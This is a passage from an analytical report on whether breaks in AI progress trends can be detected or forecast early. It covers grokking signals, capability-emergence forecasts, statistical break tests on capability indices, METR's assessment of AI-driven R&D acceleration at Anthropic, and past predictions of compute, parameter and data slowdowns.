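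Here $\theta_{AB}$ and $\theta_{BA}$ are the parameters after training on the two batches in each order, $g_A$ and $g_B$ are the adjustments computed from each batch, and $\eta$ is the step size. The alarm is triggered when $\mathcal{D}$ exceeds both 20 and ten times its initial level. In 13 runs on a task that turns commands such as "jump twice" into actions, 12 networks grokked, and the alarm preceded grokking in 11 of them. On a second task, with nested brackets, it preceded grokking in all 15 networks that grokked.

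Nearly every network in these runs grokked, so the runs provide little evidence about false alarms. The signal is also a poor guide to when grokking will happen. In the slowest runs, it appeared so early that the warning covered 90% to 97% of the time until grokking. Xu fitted the warning time on the first task as $0.149\,t^{1.18}$, where $t$ is the number of steps until grokking. For $t$ above about 39,000, this formula gives a warning longer than $t$ itself, which is impossible, and the slowest run took about 115,000 steps. There is stronger evidence that the signal is related to the cause of grokking. Training changes that increased the effect of batch order made grokking come sooner on both tasks, and suppressing the associated parameter movements delayed or prevented it.

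It is also unclear how relevant grokking is to frontier models. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that researchers who produced grokking outside its usual small tasks did so artificially, by starting networks with greatly enlarged weights. Barez and colleagues say nobody has shown that quantitative results on grokking carry over to large-scale training.

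### A forecast tested against runs that could not succeed

Few studies of early signs inside networks report false alarms, but *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026), a single-author preprint, does. Howe trained 30 small language models that differed only in their random starting values. All 30 learned to continue repeated patterns, after 5,650 to 7,400 steps. The early sign was the formation of a component that attends to the previous token, which is simpler than the induction heads that build on it.

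This component formed a median of 975 steps before the ability appeared, or about 15% of the training up to that point. The 30 models gained the ability in almost the same order as they formed the component (a rank correlation of 0.977). A threshold on total loss ranked the models equally well but gave a median warning of only 50 steps, so it essentially detected the jump as it happened. Howe used half the models to set forecast intervals 300 steps wide, and these contained the step at which the ability appeared for all 15 of the others. This was a useful but modest improvement over a simple guess, since a constant prediction of 6,525 steps would never have been wrong by more than 875.

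The 15 comparison models could not learn the ability, because their training text had no repetition or their design was too simple. None of them triggered an alarm. Howe then created an artificial language in which attending to the previous token was useful in itself. In that language, all ten models that could not learn the ability triggered false alarms. A stricter rule, which also required some improvement in the model's behaviour, produced no false alarms in either language. Zero false alarms across all 33 models in the study that could not learn the ability is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 9%, at 95% confidence.

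The 975-step rule stopped working when the training procedure changed. Halving either the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) or the batch size more than doubled the gap between the sign and the ability's appearance. Howe replaced the rule with a proportional one, in which the ability appears at about 1.19 times the step number of the alarm, and this held in five new runs with another learning rate. In other experiments, on grokking, the monitor that best avoided false alarms on ordinary runs no longer gave advance warning when the procedure changed. A simpler signal still did, but it was more prone to false alarms.

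These tests also need an agreed date for the break, which can be hard to establish even afterwards. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (Manna, Snyder and Tabor, 2026) tracked 67 types of grammatical contrast while a language model trained for 30,800 steps. For nine that the model learned late, one statistical method dated the change to step 20,367 on average and another to step 6,994, so whether a forecast counts as early or late could depend on the method.

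### Predicting the scale at which an ability appears

Forecasting across models of different sizes is closer to the problem of predicting AI trends. Snell and colleagues asked whether models that still perform at chance can be used to predict when larger ones will do better. They used fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of a particular task. Fine-tuned models start to improve on a task at a smaller scale than models given only a few examples in the prompt, and more fine-tuning data lowers that scale further.

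They described accuracy as flat until the model's general loss $L$ falls below a critical value $E$, and as rising in a straight line after that. The critical value depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, $D$:

$$\text{accuracy} = A\max(E(D)-L,\,0)+B, \qquad E(D)=k(\log D)^{\alpha}+C$$

After fitting the constants, they reduced $D$ to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt to get the loss at which the ability should appear without fine-tuning. They fitted the formula to copies of the 3-billion-parameter version of OpenLLaMA, an openly available model from 2023, saved at different stages of training. They then checked the forecasts against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions. They counted a forecast as successful if it was within 0.1 nats of the correct loss.

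| Test | Extra compute covered by the forecast | Equivalent time at fivefold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 4.3 times | 11 months |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 times | 10 months |
| CoLA (judging grammar) | 2.3 times | 6 months |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 1.9 times | 5 months |

Even the longest of these warning times is less than half the roughly two years it takes to build a large data centre. By comparison, Snell and colleagues cite OpenAI's forecasts for abilities that had already begun to appear, which covered a thousandfold increase in compute.

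Larger models were known to improve on all four tests, so the study couldn't measure how often the method predicts an ability that never appears. Snell and colleagues also made one forecast without a known answer, predicting that Meta's Llama 2 would begin to solve a difficult set of programming problems at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. The largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion, so the forecast remains untested.

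### Repeated data as a measurable cause

Repeating training data gives a more gradual early sign, and its cause is known. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff and colleagues trained about 400 models, the largest with 9 billion parameters, and varied how often each one saw the same text. They estimated how much fresh text the repeated text was worth:

$$D' = U\left[1 + R^*\left(1-e^{-R/R^*}\right)\right]$$

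Here $U$ is the amount of unique text, $R$ is the number of repetitions after the first pass, and $R^*$ is a constant that they estimated at about 15.4. The formula gives these values:

| Passes through the text | Worth in passes through fresh text | Value of one more pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 0.80 |
| 16 | 10.6 | 0.37 |
| 40 | 15.2 | 0.08 |

Repeated text is never equivalent to more than about 16.4 times its original amount in fresh text, however often a developer repeats it. Its value starts to decline with the first repetition, but the effect on the model is small at first. After four passes, the loss of a model with 8.7 billion parameters was only 0.5% higher than that of a matching model trained on fresh text. Such a small difference would be undetectable among the other differences between frontier models. Muennighoff and colleagues could measure it because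 their models differed in almost nothing except repetition. A developer that knows how often it repeats its data can calculate its position on this curve.

Later work showed that the rate of decline depends on the training method. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim, Kotha and colleagues found that models trained repeatedly on limited data eventually got worse with standard settings, but performed considerably better when weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, was about 30 times stronger than usual. The 2023 constant therefore describes a particular way of training rather than a fixed limit on the value of text. The formula also doesn't give a date for a slowdown, because that depends on how much fresh text remains, which the section on past predictions covers.

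### From training runs to an industry-wide trend

Researchers could measure false alarms in the experiments because they repeated their runs and blocked the outcome in some of them. Nobody can rerun the AI industry's history without a given break. Howe points out that even a single frontier model has this problem, since its developer trains it once and has no run with the outcome blocked for comparison.

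The models on an experimental scaling curve also share nearly the same training recipe, while those on a frontier trend differ in design, data and training methods. Snell and colleagues warn that their forecasts may not hold for models trained differently. A forecast made in early 2024 from ordinary language models would not have accounted for the large-scale reinforcement learning used to train the reasoning models released later that year.

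The horizontal axis differs too. If the reducible part of a model's loss is proportional to $F^{-c}$, where $F$ is training compute, then over time it shrinks at the rate

$$c \times \frac{d\ln F}{dt}$$

Training experiments measure $c$. The other factor, the growth of compute, depends on investment, chips and construction. If compute growth fell from fivefold to 2.5-fold a year, the reducible loss would shrink 43% more slowly on a logarithmic scale, even if the scaling law stayed the same.

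## Statistical tests for trend breaks in AI capability data

Ho and colleagues first tried their detection method on artificial histories because AI progress has only one real history, and nobody knows when its trends broke.

### What an alarm is worth

In each artificial history, the capability of new models rose in a straight line that became steeper in a chosen year, while the difficulty of new benchmarks rose at a constant rate. Ho and colleagues generated benchmark scores from these trends and then estimated each model's capability from the scores alone, as they would for real models. They fitted a line with one break to the frontier models and estimated the date of the break from the data. They counted an acceleration as detected if the slope after the break exceeded the slope before it by a set ratio.

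At moderate noise, a doubling of the growth rate took two to three months to detect. Noise had the largest effect on this delay. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was also 27% faster when the acceleration affected all new models than when it affected only a quarter of them. Surprisingly, the size of the acceleration made little difference, and a fourfold acceleration was detected only slightly sooner than a twofold or an eightfold one.

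The first section showed that the method's false alarms would outnumber its correct ones even if it caught every acceleration. Suppose instead that it catches 90% of them, and that one period in ten still contains one. The value of an alarm then depends on the false-alarm rate, shown here at its lowest, average and highest values in the simulations:

| False-alarm rate | Probability of an acceleration after an alarm | Probability after no alarm |
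|---|---|---|
| 14% | 42% | 1.3% |
| 38% | 21% | 1.8% |
| 54% | 16% | 2.4% |

At the average false-alarm rate, an alarm raises the probability of an acceleration only from 10% to about 20%, while the absence of an alarm lowers it to about 2%. If the assumed 90% detection rate is realistic, the method is better at ruling out an acceleration than at confirming one.

If two series had independent errors, alarms in both at once would raise the probability to about 38%. But the ECI and METR's time horizons largely cover the same models, so a second alarm would raise it less.

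### The acceleration of 2024

In the real data, Ho and colleagues found a break in April 2024. Capability grew by 0.352 units a year before the break and 0.689 afterwards, or about 8 and 15 points a year on the published ECI scale. The second slope was 1.95 times the first, just below their threshold of 2, so the acceleration did not count as detected under their rule.

Other estimates differ in size and date. Epoch AI estimates that progress on the ECI accelerated by 90% and that growth in METR's time horizons accelerated by 40% in October 2024. METR's researchers suggested in 2025 that the doubling time of these horizons fell from about seven months to four during 2024, which would be a 75% acceleration.

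April 2024 is also five months before OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model in Epoch AI's data. This doesn't rule out reasoning models as the cause. Suppose they brought a sudden gain of $J$ points as well as a faster trend, with growth of $b_1$ points a year before their release and $b_2$ after it. If an analyst extends both lines until they meet, they cross at

$$\frac{J}{b_2-b_1}$$

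years before the release. With slopes of 8 and 15 and a jump of 3 points, that is about five months. A fit that forces the two lines to join can therefore date a break too early.

There are also few data points before the break. In Epoch AI's table, only four models set a new record between March 2022 and April 2024: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and an updated GPT-4 Turbo. New records were then set on ten more dates by the end of 2025, or about six a year. Earlier sections assumed ten frontier models a year, so their calculations were optimistic. The early scores are also uncertain. The interval for GPT-4's score runs from 114.6 to 132.7, a range equal to more than two years of growth at the earlier rate.

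With so few points, a reliable test would need longer than two to three months. Suppose records scatter around the trend by 1.5 points and come six times a year, and the analyst knows the earlier growth rate exactly. The standard-error formula used earlier for growth curves then implies that a change from 8 to 15 points a year would reach two standard errors after about nine months, with only about four new records. Ho and colleagues' method was faster in simulation, probably in part because it raises alarms so readily.

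METR's doubling times raise a different problem, because they depend on where the fit begins. METR's figures from January 2026 were:

| Fit starts in | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

A year without growth is a simpler explanation for the difference between the table's last two rows than a second acceleration. GPT-4 had a time horizon of about four minutes in March 2023, and so did Claude 3 Opus a year later. If a horizon stays flat for one year and then doubles every 89 days for two years, its average doubling time over the three years is 133 days, almost the same as METR's figure for fits that start in 2023. A fit that starts in 2024 leaves out most of the flat year. Growth since 2024 has still been much faster than over the whole period since 2019, so the flat year can't account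 for the whole acceleration, but it does make the acceleration look larger when 2023 is the baseline.

None of this gave advance warning. The year before the break looked more like a slowdown than the start of an acceleration. Ho and colleagues also tested a forecast that extended the trend up to September 2024 in a straight line. It was slightly too low for the following year, even though it used five months of data from after the break. They chose that date as the hardest case because reasoning models set every later record in their data.

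### Comparing curves by their forecasts

Epoch AI returned to the question in April 2026 by comparing forecasts for four series: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Its researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the data up to an early cutoff, such as June 2024 for the ECI, and measured how well each one predicted later scores. They then added one observation, refitted the curves and repeated the test until the data ran out. With this method, called expanding-window cross-validation, a curve doesn't score better for fitting noise in the earlier data.

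The main comparison used forecasts up to six months ahead. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best on the first three series. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best.

WeirdML V2 may be the exception because of how developers have trained recent models. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI notes that developers haven't concentrated their recent reinforcement learning on such conditions. The other three series consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers can train on the results. The acceleration may therefore be limited to fewer kinds of tasks than a general index suggests. But the WeirdML series includes only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the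 test could easily have missed a break.

Nobody could have fitted a line to reasoning models before they existed, so good forecasts in this test are not evidence that anyone could have anticipated the break. Predicting the next break this way would require knowing which future technique will need its own line.

The test also left future growth uncertain. Epoch AI checked the ranking of the curves by repeatedly leaving out part of the data, and several curves that bend upwards remained close to the best. They fit the past about equally well, but their long-term forecasts are very different. A straight line keeps rising at the same rate, while a hyperbolic curve,

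$$y = a + \frac{b}{t_0 - t}$$

reaches infinity at the date $t_0$.

### Slowdowns that these tests can miss

Epoch AI asked whether progress had accelerated, and its choice of curves suits that question. Five of the eight can only bend upwards, because the researchers restricted their parameters. The quadratic, for example, is

$$y = a + bt + ct^2, \qquad c \ge 0$$

If growth is slowing, the best permitted value of $c$ is zero and the quadratic becomes a straight line. The sixth curve is already a straight line. The remaining two, the separate lines for reasoning models and a line with an optional break, could become less steep, but neither levels off at a ceiling. An analyst who fitted this set to a series approaching a plateau might correctly conclude that it had not accelerated, but none of the curves would describe the plateau.

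Analysts often keep only the models that set a new record, to focus the series on the frontier. This leaves out any later model that fails to beat the record, so if progress stops, the series gets no new points and the fitted line keeps its old slope.

The time since the last record gives some evidence about whether a trend has changed, but that evidence accumulates slowly. From April 2024 to November 2025, records in Epoch AI's table came 59 days apart on average. If they came at random times at that rate, one gap in twenty would last longer than $59 \times \ln 20 \approx 177$ days. An observer would therefore need to wait about six months before a gap became unusual, and gaps that long would still occur by chance about once every three years. Before 2024, two gaps in a row lasted nearly a year each, one before GPT-4 and one after it, and faster growth followed.

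Epoch AI's researchers partly addressed this by testing other versions of the data. One included all the main numbered releases from three large developers, so a disappointing model would count. Another carried the best score forward from day to day, so a long wait for a new best score would show up as a flat stretch. Their conclusion that progress had accelerated held in every version.

### A break that depends on the measure

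A newer test shows how much can depend on the choice of measure. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI models design experiments and interpret the results, a skill Jaffe and Sherburn call experimental research taste. The models attempted eight machine-learning problems, and a separate AI agent wrote and ran the code to reduce the effect of programming skill. Human experts attempted the same problems under the same conditions, with up to 40 hours of computing on one chip.

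Jaffe and Sherburn's main measure, the compute multiplier, is the computing time the experts needed to reach a score divided by the time the model needed to reach it. A model that needs half as much time as the experts has a multiplier of 2. They ran the sup-F scan described earlier, which searches for a break at an unknown date, on the logarithms of the multipliers. They found a break on 11 December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2. The multiplier had doubled every 14.0 months before then and every 3.0 months afterwards (95% interval: 1.7 to 5.0). In their significance test, a break this strong would arise by chance less than 0.1% of the time.

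The result held up in most of their checks. They resampled the data 1,000 times under each of several changes to the method, and at least 91% of the samples still contained a significant break in every case except when they left out the two newest models, which reduced the share to 82%. The earlier trend is much less certain, with a 95% interval of 6.6 to 54 months, because only six of the 17 models in the fit came out before GPT-5.2.

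When Jaffe and Sherburn tested final scores from the same experimental runs instead, they found no significant break ($p = 0.12$). Relative to the experts, final scores doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period. With so few models, the test could have missed a moderate break, but final scores and compute multipliers also respond differently to the same progress. From GPT-5.2 to Claude Opus 5.5, the final score rose 1.6-fold, from 0.70 to 1.14 times the experts' score, while the compute multiplier rose eightfold, from 0.28 to 2.30.

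Diminishing returns could explain much of this difference. A multiplier of 0.28 means the experts needed roughly 11 of their 40 hours to match GPT-5.2's final result, so they spent the other 29 on the last 30% of their score. As models enter that range, a small improvement in score corresponds to many hours of the experts' time. Whether there was a break therefore depends on whether a forecaster cares about the quality of the result or the computing time saved.

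The choice can greatly affect forecasts. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their new doubling time into the AI Futures Model, which forecasts when AI will reach certain levels of ability, the median date for artificial superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation rather than a forecast, and it assumes that the trend since the break continues.

### Inside Anthropic

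The other recent finding of a break, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), relies on data that outsiders don't normally see. Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, its own estimates of their progress, and interviews with its researchers. The main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. METR compared the AECI's growth since October 2025 with its earlier growth and obtained the ratio of 1.9 mentioned in the first section.

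METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, as The Indian Express reports, and judged that most of it came from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. The second conclusion is much less secure. Staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, but such estimates are subjective, and changes in methods or data could have sped up progress over the same months.

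The size of the acceleration is uncertain. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR acknowledged Anthropic's earlier progress might be understated. If the true earlier rate was 20% higher than measured, the ratio falls from 1.9 to about 1.6. They also report METR's caution that the acceleration may apply only to well-specified tasks that a computer or a language model can grade. Thomas, in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles*, points out that the estimate varies more widely across methods than the 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 indicates.

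Outsiders can't check most of the supporting evidence. METR states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify, but argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would help other developers go faster.

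The assessment detected a break that few people had anticipated. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 during the year. The estimate rose as more data became available, from at least 1.5 in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 to about 1.7 in a later model's documentation, and then to 1.9 once METR included the newest internal models.

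Anthropic had signs of the change before the public did. Its public risk report in August 2026 stated that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of 2. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where it called an overall effect above 2 plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's mid-July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Like Ho and colleagues' ratio of 1.95, this estimate is so uncertain and so close to the cutoff that applying it strictly makes the result look clearer than it is.

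Internal data can also give outsiders something like an early sign. Anthropic finished training the three newest models in METR's data between July and October 2026 and had not released them when the assessment came out, so their scores showed a change that public benchmarks could show only later. For Anthropic itself, the scores only detected a change that had already happened.

The studies of real data so far all identified breaks well after they began:

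| Study | Start of break | Published | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | April 2024 | Late 2025 | About 20 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2024, the first reasoning models | April 2026 | 19 months |
| METR, on Anthropic | October 2025 | November 2026 | 13 months |
| Jaffe and Sherburn | December 2025 | October 2026 | 10 months |

These intervals include the time needed to develop the methods, and a team that monitored a series continuously could shorten them. For a company that needs two years to build a data centre, even ten months is a large part of the lead time.

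### How measurement can imitate a break

Any of these tests can also respond to a change in the measuring instrument. The simplest case is a benchmark that models have nearly mastered. Suppose capability rises at a constant rate and the score follows an S-curve, as in the ECI's formula. If the log-odds of a correct answer rise by 2 each year, the score might go from 12% to 50%, 88%, 98% and 99.8%. The annual gains are 38, 38, 10 and 2 points. A break test on these scores would show a sharp slowdown in the third year, even though capability kept rising at the same rate. Before the first of these scores, the same curve would look like an acceleration as scores rose from near zero.

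Errors in a benchmark's questions or answer key can make scores level off earlier. If 5% of the official answers are wrong, a perfect model will score about 95%, and an analyst may mistake that limit for a limit on capability.

Combining benchmarks reduces this problem, because harder tests can measure progress once scores on easier ones approach the maximum. But the problem remains for frontier models, whose scores matter most for detecting a new break. Ho and colleagues think they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because few models had done well on them yet. As better models take those tests, the difficulty estimates change, which can shift the latest part of the capability trend line.

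METR's time horizon has a similar weak point near the 16-hour limit of its earlier tasks. By the formula in the first section, a model that succeeds with probability $p$ on tasks of length $t$ has a 50% time horizon of

$$t_{50} = t \times 2^{\,\ln\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ sets how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, a horizon of 12 hours at 50% success and 70 minutes at 80%, imply a $\beta$ of about 0.41. Suppose that a suite's longest tasks take eight hours, that there are ten of them, and that $\beta$ stays the same:

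| Successes on ten eight-hour tasks | Implied 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| 6 | 16 hours |
| 7 | 33 hours |
| 8 | 82 hours |
| 9 | 320 hours |

One more success can more than double the estimate. In practice, a single task has less influence because METR fits its curve to all its tasks, but METR still has to extrapolate once a model can do most of the longest ones.

In June 2026, METR obtained time-horizon readings of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it treated the results, and did not consider them robust. The highest and lowest are 4.6 doublings apart, or about 20 months of growth at the doubling time since 2023. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours in February. The trend predicted roughly a doubling between the two models, but the lowest reading for GPT-5.6 Sol implies no growth and the middle one implies a sixfold increase.

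Revisions to the data can also change the apparent trend. In March 2026, METR corrected its calculations, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 dropped from 14.5 hours to 12, the equivalent of about five weeks of growth. If only the last model in a one-year series fell by that much, growth between the first and last models would appear about 10% slower on a logarithmic scale. Two months earlier, METR's larger task suite had the opposite effect, shortening the estimated doubling time.

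METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, which should make high values more reliable but also changes what the series measures. To tell a real break from one caused by the new tasks, an analyst needs scores for the same models on both the old and new suites. If older models' scores also shift between suites, at least part of the apparent break comes from the new tasks.

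## Predicted slowdowns in training compute and data, compared with what happened

An arithmetic operation or a word of text counts the same in every year, so forecasts about training compute and data are easier to check than forecasts about capability. Forecasters who expect either one to slow usually calculate when growing use will meet a limit. Suppose use stands at $D$ and grows at a rate $g$ a year in natural-log units, while the limit stands at $S$ and grows at a slower rate $h$. The two meet after

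$$t = \frac{\ln(S/D)}{g-h}$$

years. If the true limit is $k$ times higher than the forecaster believed, they meet $\ln k/(g-h)$ years later. With a fixed limit, a tenfold mistake shifts the date by less than a year if use grows more than tenfold a year, but by more than four years if it grows by 70% a year.

### Training compute

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) gives the best-known early estimate. In selected results from 2012 onwards, the compute used in the largest training runs doubled every 3.4 months, or grew about 11.5-fold a year. (OpenAI's original figure was 3.5 months, according to AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018).) Most of the growth came from researchers paying for more chips to use in parallel. OpenAI expected cost to limit this eventually, but considered absolute limits far away because the largest runs used hardware worth a few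 million dollars, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware.

At that growth rate and with constant prices, the hardware for a training run would go from $5 million to $1 trillion after 17.6 doublings, or five years. Less than two months after the trend was reported, Carey (2018) argued that such experiments would quickly become unaffordable. The forum post *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* reports that the largest run grew by less than one doubling between 2018 and 2021, after about ten doublings in the previous three years.

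Lohn and Musser (2022) worked out the affordability argument in detail in *AI and Compute*, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). At the cloud prices of the time, the trend implied that at the end of 2021 a training run would cost $450 million, and that by June 2026 it would cost more than the US economy produces in a year. It also implied that by the end of 2025 a single model would need every AI chip in every data centre for three years. They added that coordinating thousands of chips was becoming difficult, because the chips have to keep exchanging results.

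They predicted that the trend would break within two to three years but gave no new growth rate, and said the slowdown might already have begun. GPT-3, released in 2020, had used about 3,600 petaFLOPS-days (one is $8.64 \times 10^{19}$ operations), compared with the 20,000 expected from the trend. Elsewhere in the report, they describe the trend as more or less uninterrupted up to GPT-3, though a fivefold shortfall is easy to overlook on a chart that covers a 600,000-fold increase.

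Large errors in the assumptions would hardly have changed the predicted dates. If computing prices halved every two years, the cost of a training run would pass US economic output only 11 months later than predicted, and ten times as many chips would have let the trend continue for one more year.

Lohn and Musser were right about the 3.4-month trend. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, took $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations, or about 230,000 petaFLOPS-days. The old trend would have reached about 18 million petaFLOPS-days by then, roughly 80 times more. But Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models*, from 2024, dates the main slowdown at the frontier to around 2018, four years before Lohn and Musser's report. By that dating, they detected the slowdown after it had begun.

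They wrongly expected progress to depend much more on efficiency than on massive increases in compute, and they advised governments to invest in talent instead of simply outspending rivals. *Summary of Scaling AI*, a later CSET paper, also suggested that demand for the largest models was slowing. But training compute kept growing about fivefold a year. Epoch AI puts the total increase since 2020 at about 10,000-fold among the top five models. Individual models can still fall below the trend, as GPT-5 probably did (see the section on decisions by investors and developers).

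### How the sample creates a break

Whether training compute slowed at all, and when, depends on which models an analyst includes. Epoch AI's 2024 analysis fitted the same database in several ways:

| Models included | Start of data | Break | Growth per year after the break, or overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 | None clearly supported | 4.1-fold |
| Ten largest at any time | 2010 | January 2018 | 3.3-fold |
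| Ten largest, without two AlphaGo models | 2010 | January 2018 | 4.2-fold |
| Ten largest language models at any time | June 2017 | June 2020 | 5.0-fold |

AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go-playing systems from 2017, used most of their compute to simulate games. They used far more compute than other models of their time, and OpenAI's data ended shortly after them. Such outliers can make a steady trend appear to slow sharply. Suppose that compute grows fivefold a year, but one model at the end of a five-year record lies 20 times above the trend. Someone who compares only the endpoints will measure 9.1-fold annual growth up to that model, then 2.7-fold annual growth over the next five years, from that model to an ordinary one. Fitting a line to many models reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it.

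The start date also affects whether a series shows a break. Language models were small in 2017 and grew much faster than the field until they caught up with the largest AI systems around 2020, when their growth slowed. The fivefold trend since 2020 looks so steady partly because it leaves out the earlier, faster growth.

Epoch AI suggests that something similar may explain the break in 2018, though it isn't confident in this explanation. Early experiments used little of the available compute, so researchers could scale up quickly until they needed large dedicated clusters. If this explanation is right, the useful early sign was the shrinking gap between the compute researchers used and what they could easily obtain.

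Data from before GPT-3 give growth rates in training compute of between threefold and sevenfold a year, depending on the sample. Extended to GPT-4's release, these rates give forecasts that differ by a factor of about ten. GPT-4 falls within that range, but it could have done so even if growth had slowed substantially.

*Slowdown After 2028*, a 2025 forum post, applies the affordability argument to the newer trend. It predicts that the compute of frontier training systems will grow by only about 1.4-fold a year once spending stops rising, down from 3.55-fold. A system that continued the trend would cost about $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030, which the post argues would be unaffordable unless AI had become a transformative commercial success. Costs in this forecast rise 2.35-fold a year, much more slowly than in Lohn and Musser's, which makes the date of the slowdown less certain.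 If investors were willing to spend ten times as much, the slowdown would come 2.7 years later.

### Parameter counts

Lohn and Musser's concern about managing large models fits what happened to parameter counts better than what happened to compute. To illustrate future needs, they imagined GPT-4 as a model with 17.5 trillion parameters, 100 times as many as GPT-3, that would take at least 450,000 petaFLOPS-days to train. The real GPT-4 had 1.8 trillion parameters, according to *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024). It used about half the compute they had imagined but only a tenth of the parameters.

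Parameter counts had been growing even faster than compute. Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues found in *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap* (2022) that language models grew roughly 100,000-fold between 2018 and 2022, or about 18-fold a year. The research firm Omdia estimates that parameter counts rose more than 100-fold from 2019 to 2021 but have grown only about 5% a year since then (Cyprus Mail, 2026).

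In Erdil's figures, the halt came later. Model size grew tenfold from GPT-3 to GPT-4, then fell, and the leading models of late 2024 were roughly ten times smaller than GPT-4. The two accounts are compatible if they differ on whether to count Google's Switch-C, a 2021 mixture-of-experts model that uses only some of its parameters for each token. *The Ecological Footprint of Neural Machine Translation Systems* (2022) lists Switch-C at 1.6 trillion parameters. GPT-4 was only 12% larger, so growth stopped in 2021 if Switch-C counts and continued until 2023 if it doesn't.

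The clearest early sign was a result that DeepMind researchers published in March 2022. Their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, outperformed Gopher, a model four times larger trained with the same amount of compute. Chinchilla did better because it was trained on about four times as much text. The researchers concluded that developers should increase parameters and data in equal proportion, with about 20 tokens of training data for each parameter.

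This result implies much slower growth in parameters. If $N$ is again the number of parameters, $D$ the number of tokens and $r = D/N$, the earlier rule that training takes about $6ND$ operations gives

$$C = 6rN^2, \qquad N = \sqrt{\frac{C}{6r}}$$

where $C$ is training compute. With $r = 20$, GPT-3's compute of about $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations was best suited to 50 billion parameters, but GPT-3 had 175 billion. The best size for GPT-4's compute was about 410 billion. A 67-fold increase in compute therefore justified only 2.3 times as many parameters as GPT-3 already had.

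After that correction, parameters should still have grown by $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.2$-fold a year if compute grew fivefold, so Chinchilla explains a slowdown but not a halt. For $N$ to stay constant, $r$ has to grow as fast as compute. Developers had a reason to increase $r$, because smaller models cost less to run. The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate* reports that Epoch AI's analysts also cite unexpectedly high demand, which rewarded cheaper models, and distillation, in which a large model helps train a smaller one. Omdia emphasises AI agents, which rely on outside tools for some of their performance. That may help explain why models have stayed small, but agents became common too late to have caused the halt.

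If model size stopped growing in 2021, the Chinchilla result, published in March 2022, came too late to warn of the change. If growth stopped with GPT-4, the result gave anyone who understood it about a year's warning. In July 2022, Villalobos and colleagues still described the growth in model size as an acceleration.

The halt in model growth would also have been a misleading sign for other trends. An Omdia analyst noted that sustained slowdowns in model growth used to accompany "AI winters", periods when interest and funding collapsed. This time, training compute kept growing at about the same rate, and capability improved faster in 2024.

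### Text data

The Chinchilla result favoured more data over larger models, which made a shortage of text seem more likely. Later in 2022, *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) estimated how much text existed and when developers would use all of it. The largest training sets contained about 2 trillion words and were doubling in size every 15.8 months. High-quality text, such as books, scientific papers and carefully selected web pages, totalled about 9 trillion words and was growing by 4% to 5% a year.

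With these central values, the formula at the start of this section gives 3.1 years, or late 2025. Their full model, which allowed for uncertainty in the inputs, gave a median of mid-2024 and a 90% interval from mid-2023 to autumn 2025. After that, training sets could grow only as fast as the stock of text, at 4% to 5% a year instead of about 70%. They expected lower-quality text to run out between 2030 and 2050.

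Training sets grew faster instead. *Slowdown After 2028* cites two models from 2025, Qwen 3 and Llama 4 Scout, whose developers reported training on 36 trillion and 40 trillion tokens. A token is about 0.8 words, so the largest sets had grown about 16-fold in two and a half years, or threefold a year. They were also more than three times as large as the estimated stock of high-quality text. Some of those tokens may not have been human-written text, but that is unlikely to account for the whole difference.

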